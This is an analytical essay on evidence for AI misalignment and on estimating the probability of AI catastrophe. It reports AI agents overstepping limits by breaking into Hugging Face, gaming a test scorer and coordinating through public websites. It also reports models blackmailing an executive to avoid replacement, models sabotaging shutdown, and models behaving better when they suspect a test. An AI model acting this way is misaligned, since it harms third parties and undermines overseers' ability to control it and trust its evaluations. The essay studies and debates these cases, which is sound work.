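Nguyen and colleagues think words like "rogue" and "misaligned" help OpenAI avoid blame. They argue that a model's outputs result from people's decisions, and that OpenAI's managers set the goals and limits. They describe the incident as a 64-day series of ordinary operational failures, from the first ignored signs in May to the copy still running on 29 July. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating.

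If they are right, the same models should behave well under proper safeguards, and incidents should cluster where companies have been careless. The best evidence for this comes from a follow-up experiment in which OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standard instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. It found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI says that in a separate case, at the testing firm Irregular, a model got onto the internet because someone had configured the test incorrectly.

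A hundredfold reduction in misbehaviour may still not be enough. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose it launched 20,000 and, without safeguards, 5% of them would attack outside systems. That makes 1,000 agents, and a hundredfold reduction leaves 10. In July a single agent found a way into Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it within hours. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents beforehand, but the agents got through by finding flaws nobody knew about.

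Who is to blame is also a separate question from whether the models are dangerous. OpenAI may deserve all the blame that Nguyen and colleagues give it, but ordinary software left running for a week on a badly secured network doesn't break into another company. Poor containment let the agents get so far, but they tried because of something about the models. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz likewise called the incident a colossal failure of supervision on top of the misalignment.

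Critics often add that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but it had told them to hack a practice target, and several agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. However, Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the agents' exact instructions. If these included something like "succeed by any means", the models were following orders more closely than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI could easily publish the instructions, which would help settle this.

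### Newport's narrow class of agents

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) thinks the danger comes from one unusual kind of system, not from AI in general. An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and then carries it out. The agents in the summer's attacks also had hacking tools and information, models that had lost their usual guardrails, and hardly any limits on the actions they could carry out. They ran for very long periods without supervision and were built to keep trying indefinitely. Newport thinks companies should stop building agents of this kind and would lose almost no revenue by doing so.

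This predicts that agents without those properties will cause little trouble. Newport notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. The persistence of the agents behind the attack clearly mattered too. OpenAI found that they had used an enormous amount of reasoning, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

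The day Newport published his essay, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites while working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. Looking up cancer statistics doesn't require hacking tools, so Newport's class is too narrow. But the consequences were much milder than those of the July attack, which suggests that the tools and missing guardrails made that attack more serious but were not the reason agents went beyond their limits.

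A wider version of his claim, covering any persistent agent that nobody is watching, fits the facts better. But businesses would then give up more by adopting his remedy, because they want agents that can work for days without help. This version differs from Soares's explanation mainly on whether supervision will keep working as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. So far, no published case shows agents doing anything as serious as the July attack with all of a company's normal safeguards in place. Such a case would be strong evidence against the views of both Newport and Nguyen and colleagues. Several years without one, as agents became much more capable, would be evidence against Soares's view.

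### Blackmail in a fictional company

Before the break-in, the best-known evidence of misalignment was an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account. In the main scenario, the model's goal was to promote American competitiveness. It then read that the company was changing direction, and that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon.

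Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When Lynch and colleagues varied the story, they found that either the conflict over goals or the threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail in some models. Blackmail almost disappeared when they removed both. Telling the models not to do such things reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

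These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an office. Lynch and colleagues deliberately closed off the harmless ways for the model to reach its goal, and they showed it the affair and the deadline with few distractions. The setup resembled a thriller, and language models have learned from many thrillers, so the model may have been following a familiar plot. The researchers knew of no case of this behaviour in real use. The experiment showed that safety training had not ruled out blackmail, which is a real finding, but a much smaller one than "AI blackmails people 96% of the time".

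### Lessons from the apes

A month later, Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but she may have been signing about the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace spent years teaching another chimpanzee, Nim, and believed Nim was producing sentences. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers or responding to their prompts.

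Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research makes similar mistakes. It relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and clear hypotheses, and describes what models do in words that assume human-like intentions. They don't argue that scheming is impossible or unimportant. Their institute tests for such dangers, so it is hard to accuse them of protecting the industry.

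Part of this criticism does not apply to the blackmail experiment, which ran each scenario many times and included controls that showed which features of the story mattered. But "blackmail" still describes something a person does on purpose. A more neutral description would be that the model wrote a threatening email in a story that led up to one, which leaves open whether it would do so elsewhere.

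Some later work supports the critics. Palisade Research had reported that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated this behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models they tested stopped resisting when told clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The models had apparently received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one.

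Other researchers designed better experiments. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert rule-breaking before and after training them against it. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. This before-and-after comparison is the kind of control that the ape researchers often lacked.

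The Hugging Face investigation answers the complaint about anecdotes even more directly, because Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts. Nobody had written a story for the agents to act out, and OpenAI's hundredfold comparison provides a control. But the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They describe agents as curious or excited, as Washoe's trainers might have done, but a break-in would appear in the server logs whatever words they used. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, so they can test explanations instead of inferring motives from what the agents wrote.

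### When a model suspects a test

Lynch and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random. But in their own tests, Schoen and colleagues found evidence that recognising a test made models break fewer rules.

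This is a problem for both reassuring and alarming results. A model may behave well only because the situation looks like a test. It may also do something drastic that it would never do to a real person, because it takes the scenario for a puzzle or fiction.

Newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Considering that possibility isn't the same as believing it. The table shows what researchers would measure for two very different models if each held that belief in 96% of test runs and never in real use.

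| | Misbehaves when it believes it is in a test | Misbehaves when it believes the situation is real | Rate researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that behaves well for the examiner | 1% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Model that treats tests as a game | 20% | 1% | 19.2% |

The model with the better score would be 20 times as likely to misbehave in real use. Researchers therefore can't rank models by such scores unless they know how suspicion affects each one.

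In Anthropic's latest results, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That appears to be a large improvement, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reported that the new model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic admits that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

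Researchers can sometimes reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic weakened the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that the model's good test results had depended partly on its suspicion.

A model that believes it is being tested can still do harm if it can reach real systems. Critics sometimes dismiss misbehaviour because the model knew it was in a test, and that belief does make its behaviour harder to interpret. But the Hugging Face agents knew they were in a test, since they were trying to fool its scorer, and they still broke into a real company. One of them wrote that the group was attacking a third party, possibly outside its intended task.

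### Low risk because of limited abilities

The most useful recent assessment of misalignment is METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. Critics who call the warnings exaggerated can fairly cite that judgement, because METR has looked for dangerous behaviour more closely than almost anyone outside the AI companies.

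But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

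Limited ability is a good reason to expect no catastrophe from the models of July 2026, but not from their successors. A misaligned model becomes dangerous once it is able to do serious harm, even if its aims stay the same. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, so limited ability may not be reassuring for long. The review would have been much stronger evidence against the warnings if it had found the risk low because the models' aims were reliably good.

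## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

A risk that METR calls low could be one in a hundred or one in a million. Many people who worry about AI prefer to give a number called *P(doom)*, the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that people asked about P(doom) more often after Coxon's post and Hubinger's "more than 10%".

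### What "more than 10%" can mean

Anyone can check a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain, because it should rain on about one in ten of the days with that forecast. Hubinger's figure can't describe a frequency like this, since there is only one next decade. It describes how strongly he believes that humans will be extinct by 2036. If he is consistent, he should think this at least as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls.

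A person's P(doom), their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, means little unless they say what counts as doom, by when and on what conditions. In 2023 Paul Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also says 50%, but only if someone builds a superintelligence. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. A newspaper ranking of these people by P(doom) would therefore compare estimates of different things.

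### Frequencies, models and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation of how that probability was derived. They say a forecaster can derive a probability from past frequencies, a model or judgment, and none of these works for extinction by AI.

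Car insurers estimate risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents, and the estimate doesn't change much if they define "similar" a little differently. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these is much help in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology.

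A good model can make up for a lack of historical cases. No human has seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often one that large should occur. They can also state a baseline risk, which is the chance of a hit if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. As one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable if only to sell them.

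Joe Carlsmith, whose argument Thorstad examined, tried to build a model anyway. In 2021 he split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, judged how likely each was if the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith multiplies the six probabilities correctly, but each one is a judgment. If each were ten percentage points higher (with the last capped at 100%), the result would be about 13%. If each were ten points lower, it would be less than 2%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%.

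Even a much better model could be wrong, and Bostrom has argued that forecasters must allow for that. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the risk is really 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the guess about how wrong the model might be.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People trust a doctor's judgment without an explanation if the doctor's diagnoses usually turn out to be right. But an excellent record of predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on.

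Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who overestimate rare events. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance loses only 0.0001 points, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance loses practically nothing. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be confident that the Brier score would rank the perfect one higher.

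The trillion figure is misleading because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about fairly ordinary events. A test made up of rare events would work far better. If someone correctly gave each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. A few hundred suitable questions could therefore identify a forecaster who gives one-in-a-million risks a 1% chance. But skill at forecasting floods and bank failures still may not carry over to superintelligence.

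### Why give a number at all

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers about the future. In the project's *FAQ* on its methods, she argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, and she would rather have the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

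Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice supports her point. They tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Another reader objected that uncertainty is a problem for this advice too, because it is hard to know that a precaution is unnecessary without some idea of how big the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and reply that people who want to restrict others' freedom must carry the burden of proof, which may be a good rule but doesn't show that the risk is small.

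Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, adds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who is usually right about AI progress. A commentator who only says that the danger is "serious" or "overblown" can't build such a record. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and agree that success with those is evidence of future success. But they disagree with Hickman about whether that skill extends to forecasting extinction.

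### Tournaments, surveys and panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate test of this, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It included 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. From June to October they made forecasts, read one another's reasons and tried to change one another's minds, and those who succeeded were paid. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

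Months of argument hardly moved either group. A follow-up study then recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer, but they expected the best one to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes. The sceptics then gave 30% and the worried group 40%, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about how soon things could go wrong.

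The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are out of date, as are those from a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

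Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear war. Other critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. However, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the median answer among people who had barely thought about the subject was also 5%. Even if everyone who didn't reply thinks the risk is negligible, roughly 1,400 researchers, or 7% of those invited, put it at 5% or more. This refutes the claim that nobody in the field is worried, but it doesn't show that the worried researchers are right.

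AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and summarises the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The most recent detailed figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They considered a world in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

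| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

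The last figure is much less alarming than Hubinger's, though the two look similar. He puts the chance that everyone will die within ten years at more than 10%. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at only 5%, and most people would survive that catastrophe. But the panel answered between 19 May and 10 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and some members may have changed their minds since.

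The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70%, even though that group had shown little concern about extinction in 2022.

Opinions on policy have hardened too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This result isn't an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, since a researcher could want to slow down because of a 1% risk or a 50% one.

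### How the wording changes the answer

The institute also asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

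Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. Nobody had repeated the finding when she replied, and she can't see why someone who means 0.0001% would write 5% when they could write 0% or 1%. That is a fair answer for people used to numbers, but her survey has a similar, smaller problem. She and her colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, but mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

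"Catastrophe" also means different things in different studies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*. But they could count an outcome as catastrophic if it killed a million people, cost more than $100 billion or had intangible effects on the scale of civilisation. The institute's 2026 panel used "catastrophe" to mean more than 800 million deaths.

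The two groups still seem to disagree after allowing for their different definitions. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The 2026 panel's answers imply only about a 15% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The disagreement is smaller than these figures suggest, because the 18 risks overlap and "intangible effects" could cover a lot. But by citing one group or the other, a journalist could honestly report either that experts expect an AI catastrophe soon or that they don't.

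Who is asked matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as the 2023 survey to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject. Their median answer before the talk was 40–60%, about ten times that of the AI researchers.

Even professional forecasting researchers can misread their own survey questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a figure for the likelihood of rapid AI progress in *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the first results from its LEAP panel. It had asked panellists to predict how other panellists would later describe the pace of progress. A panellist who was sure that 28% of the panel would call progress slow would answer 28% without believing there was a 28% chance of slow progress.

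### Who has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability they assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
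| Score reached on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The group that thought extinction less likely was therefore also more surprised by AI's progress. This weakens any low estimate that depended on AI improving slowly. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that if anyone's numbers deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually beat specialists, but they didn't here. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends.

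Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. This counts against Hickman's hope that a record on questions about the nearer future would show whom to trust about extinction, though that could change when more answers arrive in 2030.

Later forecasts have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that experts gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to solve one about a year later, in 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest software tasks AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours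 before the survey closed.

People who worry about AI have done better on this kind of question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts from a group in which three-quarters of people saw a more than 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate.

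Individual sceptics have underestimated what AI could do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no language model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could explain this within a year. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get As on five of his six exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of the exams that March.

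Warnings of harm also have a poor record. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than any current chatbot, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, "10 years at most", but it had not happened by 2024.

The sceptics mostly misjudged what AI would be able to do, and the warners mostly misjudged how soon it would hurt people, so their errors don't cancel out. Matthew Barnett, who took the other side of Caplan's bet, was right about capabilities but still wrote a sharp critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Someone who expects AI to keep beating forecasts therefore needs a further argument to conclude that it will kill people.

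### What insiders' belief is worth

People inside AI companies can see things that forecasters can't, because they work with models months before the public hears of them and learn about failures first. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". OpenAI staff noticed their agents' forbidden internet access about two months before the public heard of the break-in. Two employees had correctly warned executives about poor monitoring, which no outsider could have done.

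Forecasting extinction requires knowledge of more than AI, such as how governments respond to an emergency and how supplies of food and power break down. The science writer Philip Ball and the linguist Emily Bender object to treating AI researchers as authorities on how societies fail. Geoffrey Hinton's record illustrates their point. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. He was a leading expert on neural networks, but a decade later hospitals were still hiring radiologists.

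Grace and her colleagues also acknowledge that the researchers they surveyed have no known skill at forecasting. Many haven't studied the arguments about AI risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind most theories of power-seeking AI. The least worried experts knew the least about these arguments. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

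The same uncertainty affects the AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and that a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people at a summit on existential risk was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The attendees had thought about the subject more than almost anyone, but most would not have attended if they had considered the risk tiny. Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees worry more has the same weakness, since either inside knowledge or a shared culture could explain it. If colleagues formed their opinions from the same few essays and conversations, their agreement provides little more evidence than one person's opinion.

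Culture can't fully explain the estimates, because the researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. But their median supports a much lower figure than Hubinger's. The 2026 panel partly meets Ball and Bender's objection by including economists and policy researchers, and its median is also well below Hubinger's figure. Secret evidence might justify his higher estimate, but METR, which has seen a good deal of Anthropic's secret evidence, judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low.

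Insiders could earn more trust by making predictions that can be checked sooner. For example, Amodei warned that agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Outsiders can at least partly check this warning, because tests of the newest agents should show by September 2027, when that period ends, whether they are anywhere near that capable.

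## How much evidence should be required before acting

How much evidence a government needs before acting depends on the action it is considering. A precaution with small enough drawbacks makes sense whether one accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% or Hubinger's 10%, while a drastic enough one may not make sense even at 10%.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. A factory can conclude from a small sample that a batch of belt buckles is sound, but a drug maker needs far better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient, because a mistake would kill people. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

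*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) applied the idea to research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. If a study finds a danger that isn't there, regulators will be too strict, at industry's expense. If it misses a real danger, the public's health will suffer. Researchers can make one of these mistakes less often by changing how strong a result must be before it counts, but they will then make the other more often. Only a better study reduces both, and such studies are expensive. A single two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

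Douglas also found such choices in how pathologists read slides. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting every doubtful case as a tumour protects the public and counting none protects the industry, though the pathologists may think they are only describing what is on the slide.

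The laboratory trial with 153 novices raises the same problem for AI. So few people succeeded that the trial had a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success, while the usual significance standard limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. A law that required safeguards only after a statistically significant result would accept both error rates, which suit a scientific journal better than an effort to prevent pandemics.

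In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) argued that Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job, which is only to say how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. The same test results might justify giving a batch of polio vaccine to monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine contains no live virus" does not specify who will receive it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who announces a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Rudner's defenders have still not refuted Jeffrey.

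Jeffrey's division of labour has a practical advantage for AI policy because it prevents people from counting caution twice. If a forecaster raises an honest estimate from 2% to 5% to be on the safe side, and a government then acts on low probabilities because the stakes are high, the government will do more than either intended. But Douglas is right that some choices about caution happen too early for any government to see.

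### The action threshold

Suppose there is a probability p of a disaster that would do damage L. A precaution costs C and reduces the probability by a fraction r. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is the cost plus the remaining risk, C + p(1 − r)L. The precaution is worthwhile when the second sum is smaller than the first, which means when

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. C and L can be measured in years of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion a year. An L of 10 is about 70 times the International Monetary Fund's 2022 estimate of what Covid-19 would cost the world economy by 2024. With that L, a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth has an rL of 1, so its threshold equals its cost. That makes the threshold 0.1% for a measure costing 0.001, or $120 billion, and 5% for one costing 0.05, or $6 trillion.

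The threshold also depends heavily on how well the measure works, which people argue about much less than they argue about p.

| Cost of the measure | Cuts the risk by 1% | Cuts it by 10% | Cuts it by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 of a year's output | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 of a year's output | 50% | 5% | 1% |

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. Even they should support the $120 billion measure if it cuts the risk by a tenth. People disagree about the $6 trillion measure. The median expert on the 2026 panel would reject it if AI progresses slowly, when the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and accept it if progress is rapid, when the chance is 10%.

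For extinction, L should be much larger than 10. If a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, as Jones assumes for Americans, and people now alive have 40 years left on average, L is around 200 even if future generations count for nothing. The $6 trillion measure is then justified if the probability is at least 0.25%. So someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, but not absurdly so, can still have good reason to support expensive precautions.

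### What the sum leaves out

C has to include the benefits a measure delays as well as the money spent on it. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a 90-day wait would lead to about 1.5 million deaths. Valuing each life at $2 million, an arbitrary figure, puts that loss at $3 trillion, or 0.025 of a year's output. If the wait cut the risk by a tenth and L were 10, the probability of catastrophe would have to be at least 2.5% to justify waiting.

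A measure can also create new risks. A worldwide halt might lead one country to threaten another's data centres, or drive development into secret laboratories. If a measure adds a probability q of some other disaster of size M, the threshold rises to (C + qM) / (rL). If the $120 billion measure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, its threshold would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%.

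The formula also compares acting now with never acting, but a government could wait a year and decide then. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% by 2050, or about 0.2% a year if spread evenly. Delaying the $6 trillion measure for a year adds an expected loss of about 0.002. If there is an even chance that the year's evidence will show the danger isn't real, waiting saves 0.025 on average, more than ten times as much. This favours delaying expensive measures, but only if the evidence will arrive and the danger is spread evenly. If most of the risk falls in the next two years, as some people at AI companies believe, a government that waits could act too late.

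In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026), who builds software for modelling institutions, divides risk into a hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. In the scenario of an AI-designed virus, the virus is what kills people, so he argues that anyone who takes the scenario seriously should demand better public health institutions at least as strongly as controls on AI. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 3%, and AI accounts for one of those three percentage points. Cutting AI's contribution by a tenth would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points, while cutting the whole risk by a tenth would lower it by 0.3. But better vaccines wouldn't stop a hostile AI from gaining control of a power grid, and for dangers like that Benthall wants more research on how societies resist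 domination.

### Pascal's mugging

The most serious objection to this method is that, because L is in the denominator, anyone can justify any measure by imagining a large enough loss. If someone counts the future lives that extinction would prevent and sets L at a quadrillion, the $6 trillion measure would be justified at a probability of only about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

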